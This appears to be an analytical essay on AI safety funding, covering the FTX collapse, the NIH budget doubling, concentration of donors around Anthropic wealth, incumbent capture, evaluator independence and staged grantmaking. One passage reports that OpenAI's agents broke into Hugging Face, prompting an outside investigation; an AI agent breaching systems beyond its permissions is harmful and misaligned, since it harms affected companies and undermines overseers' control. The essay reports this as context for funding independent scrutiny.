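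Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions, enough for about 20 people if each needed as much as Kwa's original grant. The figure excludes its grants to organizations, so the total rescue funding was larger.

A higher standard also hurts groups that never took money from the failed funder. Suppose two funders each support five groups, and all ten groups are about equally good. If one funder disappears and the other can still afford only five, it will choose the best five of the ten. On average, half of the groups left without money will be its own former grantees. In May 2022 MacAskill guessed that the Future Fund might give $300 million that year, about 30% of the money that effective altruist donors would move. Losing that much would affect nearly everyone who depended on the remaining donors.

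One commenter guessed that hundreds of people came to regret career moves they had made because of FTX money, but nobody has counted them. The fund's June figures show dozens of grants for career changes and student research, plus the summer course, which lasted only nine weeks. The total would reach hundreds only if it included people whom grantees hired, or people who changed plans because they expected money to be plentiful. Many grantees were already in the field, which made it easier for them to find related work.

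### When the NIH budget doubled and then stopped growing

Competition for money can become much worse without a fraud or even a cut. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, doubled its budget between 1998 and 2003. Then the growth almost stopped. The approximate figures for its main research grants are:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
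| NIH budget | $13.6 billion | $27.1 billion | $28.6 billion |
| Grant applications | 24,000 | 35,000 | 46,000 |
| Share funded | 31% | 30% | 20% |

NIH funded about 7,400 of these applications in 1998, before the doubling, and about 9,200 in 2006, but an applicant's chance of getting a grant fell by a third over that period. To keep the success rate at 31%, NIH would have had to fund over 14,000 applications in 2006.

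The success rate fell only after the boom, for several reasons. NIH grants usually last several years, so the grants from 2002 and 2003 used up much of the budget for later years. Research costs also rose faster than the budget after 2003. As their chances got worse, researchers sent in more applications, which lowered the success rate further.

Michael Teitelbaum described another cause in *Structural Disequilibria in Biomedical Research* (2008). American universities pay many of their doctoral students and junior researchers out of research grants, so more grant money produces more trainees, who apply for grants themselves some years later. A student who began a six-year doctorate in 2001, when grant money was growing quickly, would have finished in 2007. By then the average first-time recipient of a major NIH grant was over 40.

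Medical schools also planned new laboratories during the boom, often borrowed to pay for them, and expected future grants to cover the cost. Many opened after the growth had stopped. Universities had to repay the loans even if the laboratories were empty, so they had reason to hire more researchers who could bring in grants, which added to the competition for funding.

In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen objected to raising the science budget sharply and then stopping, though not to spending more on science, because people and laboratories can't adjust that fast and young researchers are harmed most. A slower rise to the same level would have done less damage.

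AI safety funding has grown much faster than the NIH budget did. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding were on track to rise about sixfold in two years. If they levelled off in 2027, nobody would lose a promised grant, but the training programmes would keep producing graduates. MATS alone trains roughly 300 people a year. If 80% stay in the field and each costs $200,000 a year to employ, each year's graduates would add about $48 million to the field's annual wage bill.

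Donors won't have to pay all of that, because AI companies and governments hire many of the graduates. AI safety training also takes months instead of years, so a programme can shrink soon after the money stops growing. Both differences make a long glut of trainees less likely than it was in medicine. The danger is greater for organizations that have signed long leases or promised their staff several years of work, because they can't cut back as fast as a twelve-week course can.

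### How Anthropic's wealth differs from FTX's

The biggest difference is that FTX's money turned out to belong to its customers, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees will mostly give away shares they own outright. Anthropic also sells a real product, and its shares trade on a public exchange. If the share price fell after a donation, the charity would keep the money from any shares it had already sold. The worst feature of the FTX case, years of worry about having to repay money already spent, is therefore unlikely to recur.

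Anthropic's listing settled only one of the doubts about the money. In December 2025 a commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* doubted that rich employees would give through effective altruist funds instead of choosing charities themselves. The commenter also compared worrying about the money in advance to preparing for a problem that would be nice to have. Nobody will know how employees will give until most of them can give their shares away.

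A listing makes wealth easier to sell but doesn't make it stable. *nightsky81's Shortform* (2026) relays a July CNBC report that Situational Awareness, the investment fund of Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the five people who resigned from the Future Fund, had to sell its publicly traded shares after heavy losses on AI. It was unclear whether the fund had kept its stake in Anthropic. So an investor who bets heavily on AI can be forced to sell even in a year that ends with a record AI listing.

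The founders' pledges are also not legally binding. The founders can change their minds, give to other causes, or wait for decades, and no charity could sue them. Their pledge to give away 80% of their shares shows what they intend, but an AI safety group can't count any of that money in next year's budget.

Shares already in a donor-advised account are more secure, because the donor can't take them back, but they can still lose value or go undistributed for years. A signed grant is more secure still, although the Future Fund's grantees found that even a formal commitment can go unpaid if the funder runs out of money.

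Making the pledges binding would solve only part of the problem, because a founder bound to give away 80% of their shares would still have little to give if the shares became worthless. Binding pledges could also backfire if a founder had to commit to specific causes in 2026 and chose worse ones than they would have chosen in 2028.

### One fall would hit most funders together

A group with several funders is usually safer than a group with one, but less so if they all lose money at the same time. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates what each funder will give in 2026. The amounts come to about $1.85 billion, with some money counted twice where one funder gives through another. These are some of the largest:

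| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | More than a dozen donors, none from major AI companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

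Moskovitz appears in three of the five rows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main round this year, about twice what it had planned, and $29 million of that came from him. A group with grants from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons benefits from having three sets of people judge its work, but its funding depends on fewer than three fortunes.

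Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth in AI. Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, says that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, and that these were worth $500 million early last year and now make up most of its portfolio. Nobody has confirmed those numbers. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* pointed out that Moskovitz and Tuna had given away their own Anthropic stake, which removes their personal interest in it. But if they gave it to their foundation, as Bass says, the foundation's grants still depend on the share price.

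When Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures now keep no stake by default, and the shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation. The rule is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's policy funding free of any financial interest in those companies. It covers new investments, so it does little to limit exposure from shares that Good Ventures may already own.

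A shared risk can make a group much more likely to lose all its funders at once, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a group has three funders, each with a 10% chance of stopping its grants within two years. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three stop is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a crash in AI valuations, and that each funder has an 80% chance of stopping in a crash and about a 2% chance otherwise. Each funder's overall chance of stopping is still about 10%, but the chance that all three stop is now 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 5%, which is fifty times higher.

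The 80% figure may be too high, because funders with large reserves outside AI would probably reduce their grants rather than end them. However, the group would also find it harder to replace the lost money. After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy still had a fortune that came mainly from Facebook, and it could rescue some of FTX's grantees. After a crash in AI shares, the funder best placed to organize a rescue might be cutting its own budget.

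Astralis looks like the clearest exception, because it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It expects to give about $100 million this year, roughly 5% of the total. But its donors may still own shares in AI companies as ordinary investors. Some Anthropic employees also told one of Chen's commenters that a slowdown in AI would weaken the whole economy. If they are right, even donors with no direct tie to AI would have less to give.

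### Whether the money would matter less after a crash

Chen wrote these questions in October for a meeting on AI safety strategy and published them in late November with comments from about five people. One commenter made the strongest reply to worries about a crash, arguing that if AI companies lost most of their value, it would probably be because AI had stopped improving quickly. Dangerous AI would then be further away and a dollar spent on safety would be worth less, so the field would lose its money at a time when it had less need of it.

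This has some merit, since a slowdown would give researchers more years to work, and the field could rebuild on a smaller budget. Another comment suggested that the challenge would also change, because AI systems would be much less likely to improve themselves soon. Some of the capacity built for an emergency would then be aimed at the wrong problem, even if it could still be funded.

But the reply depends on AI companies losing their value only if AI stalls. Cheaper rivals could take Anthropic's customers while the models kept improving. Chen gives another example, of the government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. Donors would then lose their wealth and the danger would remain, or grow if the competitor were less careful.

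Suppose that safety work is worth 100 while AI is advancing and 30 after it stalls, and that half of all crashes come from a stall. The average value of safety work after a crash is then 65, so the reply removes about a third of the loss. If four in five crashes came from a stall, it would remove more than half.

The reply also doesn't address the losses of people who lose their jobs, which the earlier model includes in the exit cost. That model already assumes the reply is fully correct, since it counts no lost safety work when the money doesn't come. Even so, when half of misdirected capacity could be redirected, building early required a 79% chance of the money arriving.

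The risk of a crash could by itself change whether building early is better than waiting. If there is an 85% chance that donors would give enough to AI safety in time without a crash, building early is worth 27.8 in the model and waiting is worth 25.5. A 10% chance of a crash lowers the chance of the money arriving to about 77%, and building is then worth 22.0 and waiting 23.0. The difference is small, and a group that does useful work before the surge could easily reverse it, but a funder who ignores the risk of a crash would wrongly see a clear case for building.

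A crash might also cut funding for the work that the field would find hardest to replace. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, and Stan argued that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies now depends on those companies' valuations. If AI companies were fighting to survive after a crash, they would have more reason to cut corners on safety, and groups like Redwood would have less money to investigate them.

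## Who receives a sudden surge of money

If the AI wealth arrives, a few dozen grant evaluators will have to divide far more money than they are used to. Existing organizations and their allies may then get most of it for reasons other than merit, a problem called incumbent capture. Incumbent capture would make other risks worse, because groups with a mistaken agenda could fund more work on it.

Incumbents also win grants by doing good work, and it is hard to tell whether a grant reflects merit or ties to the funder. Redwood Research's early work disappointed anonymous reviewers, yet Stan reported that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its main early funder. That grant could reflect capture, given the old ties between the two organizations, or the merit of Redwood's later work on AI control.

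To separate them, a researcher needs two applicants of equal quality, only one of whom has already won money.

### Applicants with almost the same score

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) uses every review score and funding decision for recent PhDs who applied to a €2 billion grant programme in the Netherlands. Reviewers scored the proposals, and the funder paid for the best ones until the budget ran out. An applicant just above the cutoff therefore won a grant and one just below it got nothing, even though reviewers had scored them almost equally.

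Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further research money as the narrow losers, a gap of about €180,000. Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners earned this by using the first grant to do better research. Having won a grant seems to have helped applicants win the next one. The gap also widened because the losers applied for other grants less often after a rejection.

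The study shows that a funder can create a lasting advantage by accident, but it covers only people close to the funding cutoff, so it doesn't show that large differences in funding are undeserved. The effect could easily be stronger in AI safety, where a rejected founder has few other funders to try and can often get a well-paid job at an AI company instead. An inexpensive partial remedy is for funders to tell applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff how close they came and ask them to apply again.

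### Why evaluators choose names they know

Evaluators short of time turn down ideas they might have liked. The blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), it rejected some of the others because nobody could examine them in enough depth to feel comfortable funding them.

Funders can use a familiar name as a substitute for that examination. For example, a funder might have 40 proposals from established groups, half of them good, and 60 from newcomers, 30% of them good. With enough time, the funder finds all 38 good proposals and makes 20 grants to established groups and 18 to newcomers. Without time to look closely, the funder does best by giving all 38 grants to established groups, and about 19 of those grants are good. The established groups are better on average in this example, but they get 18 of their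 38 grants only because the funder lacks time.

Donors also copy one another. Suppose each donor who looks into a group judges it correctly 60% of the time and can see who gave before. If the first two give, a third with private doubts should give too, since two favourable opinions outweigh one unfavourable one. Every later donor can reason the same way. Ten names on the group's website would then reflect only the first two donors' judgements, which raise the chance that the group is good from 50% to 69%. Someone who took them for ten separate judgements would put the chance at 98%.

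New donors depend heavily on advisers. David Callahan, the editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, said in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. Coefficient Giving, Longview and Astralis offer to do the research for them. An adviser can recommend a group it already knows the same day, but may need weeks to investigate an unfamiliar one.

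Charities that know the donors have a further advantage. *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems* advises fundraisers to form real relationships with donors, without a specific request in mind. The writer discloses a conflict of interest, as their organization recommends funds to Anthropic donors. The advice is decent, but a group in San Francisco with a fundraising team can follow it much more easily than a founder abroad who has never met an Anthropic employee.

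A funder can favour some applicants through its choice of topics, before anyone applies. Moonshots, a programme outside AI safety, combines $17.25 million from the US National Science Foundation with money from the technology industry. Eight teams get $250,000 each and six months to compete for a $10 million award. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) complains that the permitted topics lean towards research that industry prefers. If that is right, judging the eight teams fairly would not remove the bias.

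### How concentrated the money is

In early 2025, Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, through what is now Coefficient Giving. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated then that many groups got about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures. If such a group lost that funding, its other donors would have to give five times as much to maintain its budget.

Funding has grown enormously since then without becoming much less concentrated. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 54% of the $1.85 billion that the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts for 2026. A narrower estimate, which counts only money for nonprofits, puts its share at 75%, or about $1.2 billion of $1.6 billion. Todd's 80% figure for individual groups is nearly two years old, and some groups have since found other funders. But a typical group's dependence on Coefficient Giving has probably not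 fallen far, because Coefficient Giving has also greatly increased its spending.

Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of each funder's share. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which is about three using the bulletin's figures.

This makes the views of a few people very important. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks and of groups linked to the rationalist community, such as MIRI and LessWrong. Dustin Moskovitz has since given MIRI $10 million and promised money to a new funding platform run by the team behind LessWrong. The later decision may well be wiser, but the groups' prospects depended on one donor changing course.

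Some funding gaps result from the law. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't pay for political campaigns and can do very little to support lobbying. An individual donor can do both. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are often two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety dollar from Good Ventures, partly because they suit donors with fewer restrictions.

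More money won't necessarily mean more independent decisions. Suppose AI wealth adds $1.1 billion a year to AI safety. If the new donors made their own choices, Coefficient Giving's share of funding would fall from 54% today to about 34%. If they sent half of the money through Coefficient Giving, its share would be 53%.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges the problem. In October 2025 it published a call for more AI safety funders, asking them to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". It also invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its own funds. That invitation works against the call for new funders, because donors who join a fund add money but not independent judgment about where it should go.

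### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Critics expect donors with AI wealth to fund safety research that AI companies welcome, and to neglect people who want to stop or strictly regulate those companies. An article in Transformer called it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI would get little of the money from Anthropic shares, while groups doing alignment research or testing models for Anthropic's safety policy would do well. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund her group. The article disclosed that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

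This bias can arise even when donors act in good faith. People who work at Anthropic mostly believe that a careful company can build powerful AI safely, or they would work elsewhere, and their colleagues and friends tend to agree. If each of them gives to the group they find most convincing, very little money will reach groups that think the company should not exist.

Unselfish donors also have a financial reason not to fund work that could lower Anthropic's share price. In late November, Anthropic's market value had slipped closer to $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). At $1 trillion, the co-founders' pledge is worth about $75 billion. If a pause in AI development cut the share price by a fifth, they would have $15 billion less to give away. A founder who keeps nothing and cares only about doing good could therefore still hesitate to pay for a campaign for a pause.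 Selling the shares early would remove this incentive, but not the founder's loyalty to old colleagues.

The donors' record is more varied than the critics suggest. Good Ventures reportedly holds billions of dollars in Anthropic shares, yet Moskovitz supported MIRI, which wants governments to halt AI development. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has funded a very wide range of groups. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and Anthropic employees have given $401,250 to four such candidates' campaigns. The company has also said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, and that it would probably do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did.

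None of this shows Anthropic staff funding an immediate pause. Regulation that a company can accept is very different from a ban on its main activity. Moskovitz and Tallinn also became rich elsewhere before investing in Anthropic, so they are a poor guide to how an engineer who has spent five years there will give. The record shows that AI wealth has paid for some radical advocacy, but not how much it will pay for in the future.

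The groups may not want the money either. On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that builds better AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". If such groups turn down donations from Anthropic staff, a later count of the little they received won't show whether they refused the money or the donors ignored them.

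Critics have proposed that, if they are right, by 2031 money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI developers will have grown more slowly than the field as a whole. Neither sign alone would be enough to show that the critics are right, since a group can also grow slowly because its work is poor.

### When evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate

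The conflict is sharpest for groups that test AI models and report on whether companies keep their safety promises. Anthropic's updated safety policy, published in February 2026, recommends outside review of companies' safety claims and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But a group that owns no shares can still rely on donors who do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, wrote that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might act as reviewers. The field is also small, and Karnofsky himself co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

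METR has the clearest rule. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk management decisions. This rule would allow a donation from an ordinary engineer at Anthropic. But METR said it has generally been much stricter in practice, and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality and its reputation for it.

Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, while the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism refuses it and also refuses personal donations from those companies' employees. As of last March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had not published any policy on gifts from employees of leading AI companies.

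Refusing money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR could assess the pace of Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it access, and a company that dislikes a report can offer less next time. Only a legal right of access for outside evaluators would fully solve this problem, and no donor can provide that.

Caps on donations would let groups accept some of the money. An evaluator could limit donations from the staff of any one AI company to 25% of the evaluator's income, so that it could survive if those donations stopped. But such a cap favours established groups. A group with $30 million from other sources could accept another $10 million, while a new group with $300,000 could accept only $100,000. If every safety group adopted the cap just as the surge arrived, the largest groups would take most of the money allowed. The cap would do less harm if it applied only to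 evaluators above a certain size.

Disclosure rules are less of a burden, since a group only has to publish the names of its large donors and where they work. Readers can then decide how far to trust a favourable report. But money often reaches a group through a fund or an adviser. A group can't name a donor it doesn't know, so the funds would have to disclose their donors too.

### Would waiting help newcomers?

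Building AI safety capacity early can strengthen established organizations. They are larger by the time the surge comes, and a funder in a hurry gives to organizations that already have managers, accountants and a bank account.

But waiting for the surge may strengthen established groups more than funding in advance would. In the first year of a surge, only groups that already exist can take much money, and a new organization needs around ten months to get going. Suppose established groups spend $90 million a year and newer ones $10 million, and no group can more than double its budget in the first year. Before the surge, a funder can add $20 million a year to either kind of group or do nothing.

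| What the funder does before the surge | Extra money established groups can take | Extra money new groups can take | New groups' share of all spending after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | $90 million | $10 million | 10% |
| Expands established groups | $110 million | $10 million | 8% |
| Expands new groups | $90 million | $30 million | 25% |

In this example, who gets the early money matters much more than whether the funder gives early. Newcomers do slightly better if the funder waits than if it expands the incumbents, but they do far better if it backs new groups.

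The table assumes that donors spend as soon as they can. A patient donor could pay people to found organizations and give those organizations most of the money a year later. Newcomers would then lose little by waiting. But donors who expect very powerful AI in 2027 or 2028 won't want to wait a year, and many donors are likely to support whoever is ready.

Backing new groups early also has a risk. The groups that Coefficient Giving helps to found in 2026 will be well known by 2028, and the same few grantmakers will have picked them. If those grantmakers have a blind spot in common, the new groups will probably share it. Waiting would at least give donors with other views a say in which groups start first.

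Coefficient Giving's actual grantmaking falls somewhere between the last two rows. Its largest AI safety grant went to a new organization, Resolution, but Geoffrey Irving, who leads it, had already worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. The money for Epoch AI will expand an existing group. Jacob Tsimerman is the best example of a newcomer, but he is a leading mathematician, and few outsiders arrive with so strong a reputation. Because new organizations can be led by people already in the field, counting them would overstate how open the field is.

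### Lightcone Commons

Several new ways of giving money are meant to let more people decide who receives it. The most ambitious in AI safety is a platform that Habryka launched for anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year (*Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Evaluators investigate and rank projects. Funders choose which evaluators to follow, or rank projects themselves, and nobody can veto someone else's grant.

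When two funders want to support the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one has $10 million and would give up to $100,000, and the other has $5 million and would give up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 two to one. The second funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Neither funder gains by waiting for the other to go first.

The lack of vetoes is the feature that most helps newcomers. An odd proposal needs support from only one evaluator with some money to direct, whereas an ordinary committee would need several people to agree. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied. The platform also lets funders give trusted individuals a budget for immediate grants. If others later fund the same project, they pay the individual back, so someone who backs an unknown person early can soon do it again.

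The money in the first round was much less new than the method. At launch, the tentative list of funders came to about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million, together more than 60% of the total. Two anonymous donors offered another $5 million or more. Five of the seven confirmed evaluators lead or help run existing organizations or funds in the field, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The other two are independent writers. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he had already taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times.

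These evaluators disagree with Coefficient Giving about many things, so they may well back people it would reject. That would increase diversity, but these evaluators are insiders too.

The fees could also push evaluators toward large grants to well-known groups. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so $20 million of grants pays them $400,000 in total. An evaluator earns $20,000 by persuading funders to give $1 million to one well-known group, but only $10,000 for the much longer job of finding ten unknown people who need $50,000 each. Funders can read the evaluations and stop following an evaluator who favors the large grants. But Habryka suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours on a round, and few will check many small grants in that time.

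Lightcone Commons has now decided the grants in its first round. The best measure of openness is the share of the money that went to people whom none of the participating funders had supported before, and it is worth tracking across rounds. A large number of unfamiliar names among the recipients would not prove much by itself, because the platform also imported applications from Manifund and the Long Term Future Fund.

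### Open calls, matching and regranting

Open calls reach people whom grantmakers don't already know. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications for its alignment research fund, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It asked 101 applicants for full proposals and chose 60. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million available for the research, about a fifth, so an open call doesn't remove concerns about where the money comes from. But having a public body choose the grantees is better protection than letting OpenAI choose them.

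Applications can waste a lot of researchers' time. Bak-Coleman imagines a fellowship that pays for one year of work and attracts 300 applicants who each spend a day applying, which takes more time from science than the fellowship adds. The British shortlist reduced this waste, since only about one applicant in eight had to write a full proposal, and well over half of those got a grant. Astralis Foundation goes further in its call for work on middle powers, where the first application should take less than an hour for someone with a project in mind. Short forms especially help newcomers, because established groups have staff to write long ones, but they also give a tired evaluator less to go on besides the applicant's name.

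Some funding calls are open to a wide range of applicants but mostly support work outside AI safety. Humanity AI (2026) offered $10 million to American nonprofits and invited people who had never thought they had a role in shaping AI. It covers education, work and culture, so it brings new people into decisions about AI but won't pay many of them to study whether a model could escape human control.

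Matching pledges can work against their purpose by favouring groups that already have donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes pledges that pay out only when a group raises money elsewhere, at rates such as one or three dollars for each outside dollar. The fund wants its grantees to have more donors and become more independent, and it favoured applicants who accepted such terms. At three to one, a group that needs $400,000 has to raise $100,000 from other donors. That is easier for an established group with a mailing list than for a first-time founder, who may not know anyone to ask.

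Regranting, in which a funder gives many individuals a budget to spend as they see fit, seems better suited to finding unknown people. Some regrants on Manifund went to small, unusual projects, such as $20,000 for a YouTube channel about the study of progress, but the project that got the most money from regrantors in 2025 was Forethought, an established research group. Individuals who are busy and want to be sure their money is well spent have the same incentives as institutions.

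Speed makes it harder to vet recipients. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, sensed a return to the freewheeling regranting of 2022 and asked what Lightcone Commons could do to make it go better. In the comments, Young wanted a way to report bad conduct across the field, and Austin Chen suggested a kind of court whose decisions different events and programmes could use. Without such a system, a regrantor with a day to decide about a stranger has no easy way to learn of past complaints. The safest choice is a friend or a friend's friend, so a programme meant to find new people ends up funding people its regrantors already know.

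## Which early capacity is safest, and on what terms

Funders who build early can lower their risk by choosing capacity that would be useful whichever research agendas turn out to be right. A shared record of complaints about grantees, for example, would be useful to every funder, whereas an institute founded around one theory is useful only if that theory is. Funders can also attach terms that make it easier to stop.

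### Six kinds of capacity

| Capacity | Moving it to other work | How fast it loses value | Cost of closing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grantmaking staff | Easy | Slowly | Low, since they are few | Months to years |
| Operations staff and offices | Easy | Slowly | Low for staff, high for long leases | Weeks to months |
| General research training | Easy between cohorts | Fast for engineering, slowly for judgement | Low | Several months |
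| Single-agenda institute | Hard | As fast as the agenda does | High | About a year |
| Computing budget | Very easy | Fast for owned chips | Low if rented | Days |
| Cash reserve | Very easy | Slowly, but it does no work | None | None |

The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these things. Cash and computing are the easiest to redirect, but a funder has little reason to secure them early, because anyone can rent chips soon after the money arrives. Building early makes most sense for capacity that takes a long time to create and that many agendas can use, and grantmakers fit that description best.

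Grantmakers are also cheap compared with the money they direct. Suppose a funder hires ten more than it needs today, at $250,000 a year each. If a surge comes and each can direct $20 million a year, together they can handle $200 million of grants a year. If no surge comes, the funder has spent $2.5 million for each year it kept them, and current applicants have had more attention. But if the grantmakers share a mistaken belief, it could misdirect everything they fund. Coefficient Giving brought in an almost entirely new leadership team in 2025 while raising its total giving by over 50%. New leaders may drop old assumptions, but their short record makes them harder to judge.

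Most of the risk in taking an office comes from the lease. Suppose a group can rent for $1 million a year if it signs for ten years, or $1.2 million a year if it signs for two years at a time. If it closes after two years and can sublet for half the rent for the remaining eight, the long lease costs $6 million in total and the short one costs $2.4 million. If it stays for ten years, the short leases cost $2 million more. The short lease has the lower expected cost if the chance of closing after two years is above about 36%.

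A training programme can replace its mentors and topics with each cohort, so it can correct a mistake within a few months. An institute with one agenda has no such regular point at which to reconsider. Timaeus, a small group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to AI safety, has found a partial solution. Its researchers are joining Resolution, where their agenda will be one of several. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, had left a tenured post in pure mathematics for this work, which illustrates what people can lose if their agenda fails.

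### GiveDirectly's phones

GiveDirectly's supply chain for recipients' phones is a very safe way to prepare for AI wealth. Pollard reports that the charity spent months identifying the main barriers to rapid growth. A phone costs about $15, so 100,000 cost about $1.5 million. GiveDirectly gets most of that back because it usually deducts the price of the phone from a household's first payment.

GiveDirectly will need phones even if the AI windfall never comes. Its *From proven to fit for purpose* projected $90 million of large cash transfers in 2025 and estimated that the charity could deliver at least another $250 million within a year. GiveDirectly's president, Nick Allardice, is cautiously optimistic about the AI money but admits not knowing what will happen.

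The charity has made similar investments before. In Liberia it shared the cost of ten cell towers with the phone company MTN, and the towers gave more than 2,400 adults in 21 villages their first coverage, according to GiveDirectly's *The impact of mobile phones and mobile money*. The towers would still be useful to the villagers if GiveDirectly left. The charity also works with banks to make sure remote areas have enough cash when hundreds of families withdraw money at once.

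AI safety has partial equivalents. Almost any new group needs a payroll, a legal home and somewhere to work. Many also need computing secure enough for AI companies to give them access to their newest models. Resolution expects companies to refuse access to groups without good security, and argues that a large organization can spread the cost over many projects. Small groups could spread it by sharing a secure facility. But security can also limit sharing. Resolution hopes to let other groups use its tools for automating research, but does not yet know how to reconcile that with its own security.

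An important flaw in the comparison with GiveDirectly is that a researcher with a secure computer may still be working on the wrong problem, whereas a household with a phone can receive cash, which has good evidence behind it. Shared facilities carry little risk of misdirection because they leave the choice of research open, but for the same reason they can't replace people with good judgement.

### Paying in stages

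GiveWell, which evaluates charities, worked in stages to improve GiveDirectly's cash transfer programme. *GiveDirectly — Scoping Grant for New Program Variations* (2025) describes a cheap first grant to design variations and propose pilots, with no promise to fund them. Eight months later, *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations* (2025) set out three pilots. Those in Mozambique and Uganda cost $1.5 million and $1.2 million. In Malawi, about 1,850 businesses will receive $500 or $1,000 just before nearby households get their cash, to test whether the businesses can meet the extra demand without raising prices. The Malawi pilot is part of an existing randomized trial, so GiveWell should get a fairly clear result before it considers anything larger.

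The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, stopped between two stages of funding for AI safety research. ARIA runs a £59 million programme on using mathematical proof to make AI systems safe, and it planned to give one nonprofit £18 million for machine learning research. It first funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The winner would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027, with technical milestones and light quarterly reports, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*.

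ARIA cancelled the award in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* confirms that the £18 million stayed in the programme, which now focuses on software tools and cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a later call for projects, but let existing projects run to their planned end.

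The stages saved ARIA from paying for research that had lost much of its value. ARIA had not yet chosen a team, so nobody had to dismiss staff, though the applicants had spent months on proposals for an award that no longer existed. Luck also helped, because although Dalrymple already thought ARIA would probably select no team, he had not considered stopping until the agency's chief technology officer suggested it in conversation. A scheduled review would have been a more reliable way to raise the question.

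Some funders also intervene after work has begun. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) examines ARPA-E, an American energy research agency whose staff can shorten, extend or end projects. Staff often changed projects, mostly their timelines, and reacted more to poor results than to good ones. Projects that they shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term results. That may mean the staff picked the right projects to cut, but cutting a project also reduces what it can produce. A grantmaker in alignment research would also have less evidence to act on, because energy researchers can usually measure whether a device works.

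Each stage takes grantmakers' time. If a grant takes 40 hours to assess and two later reviews take 15 hours each, the total rises to 70 hours. Manifund (2025) says grants are already very slow and restrictive, and also complains of "funder chicken", where each donor waits for another to pay first. Stages are therefore worthwhile mainly for large grants.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Resolution is looking for good reasons to expect, before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, that the AI will be safe. It wants 40–80 staff within two years and plans to automate much of its research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million, about a third of the grant, that depends on hiring success and computing needs.

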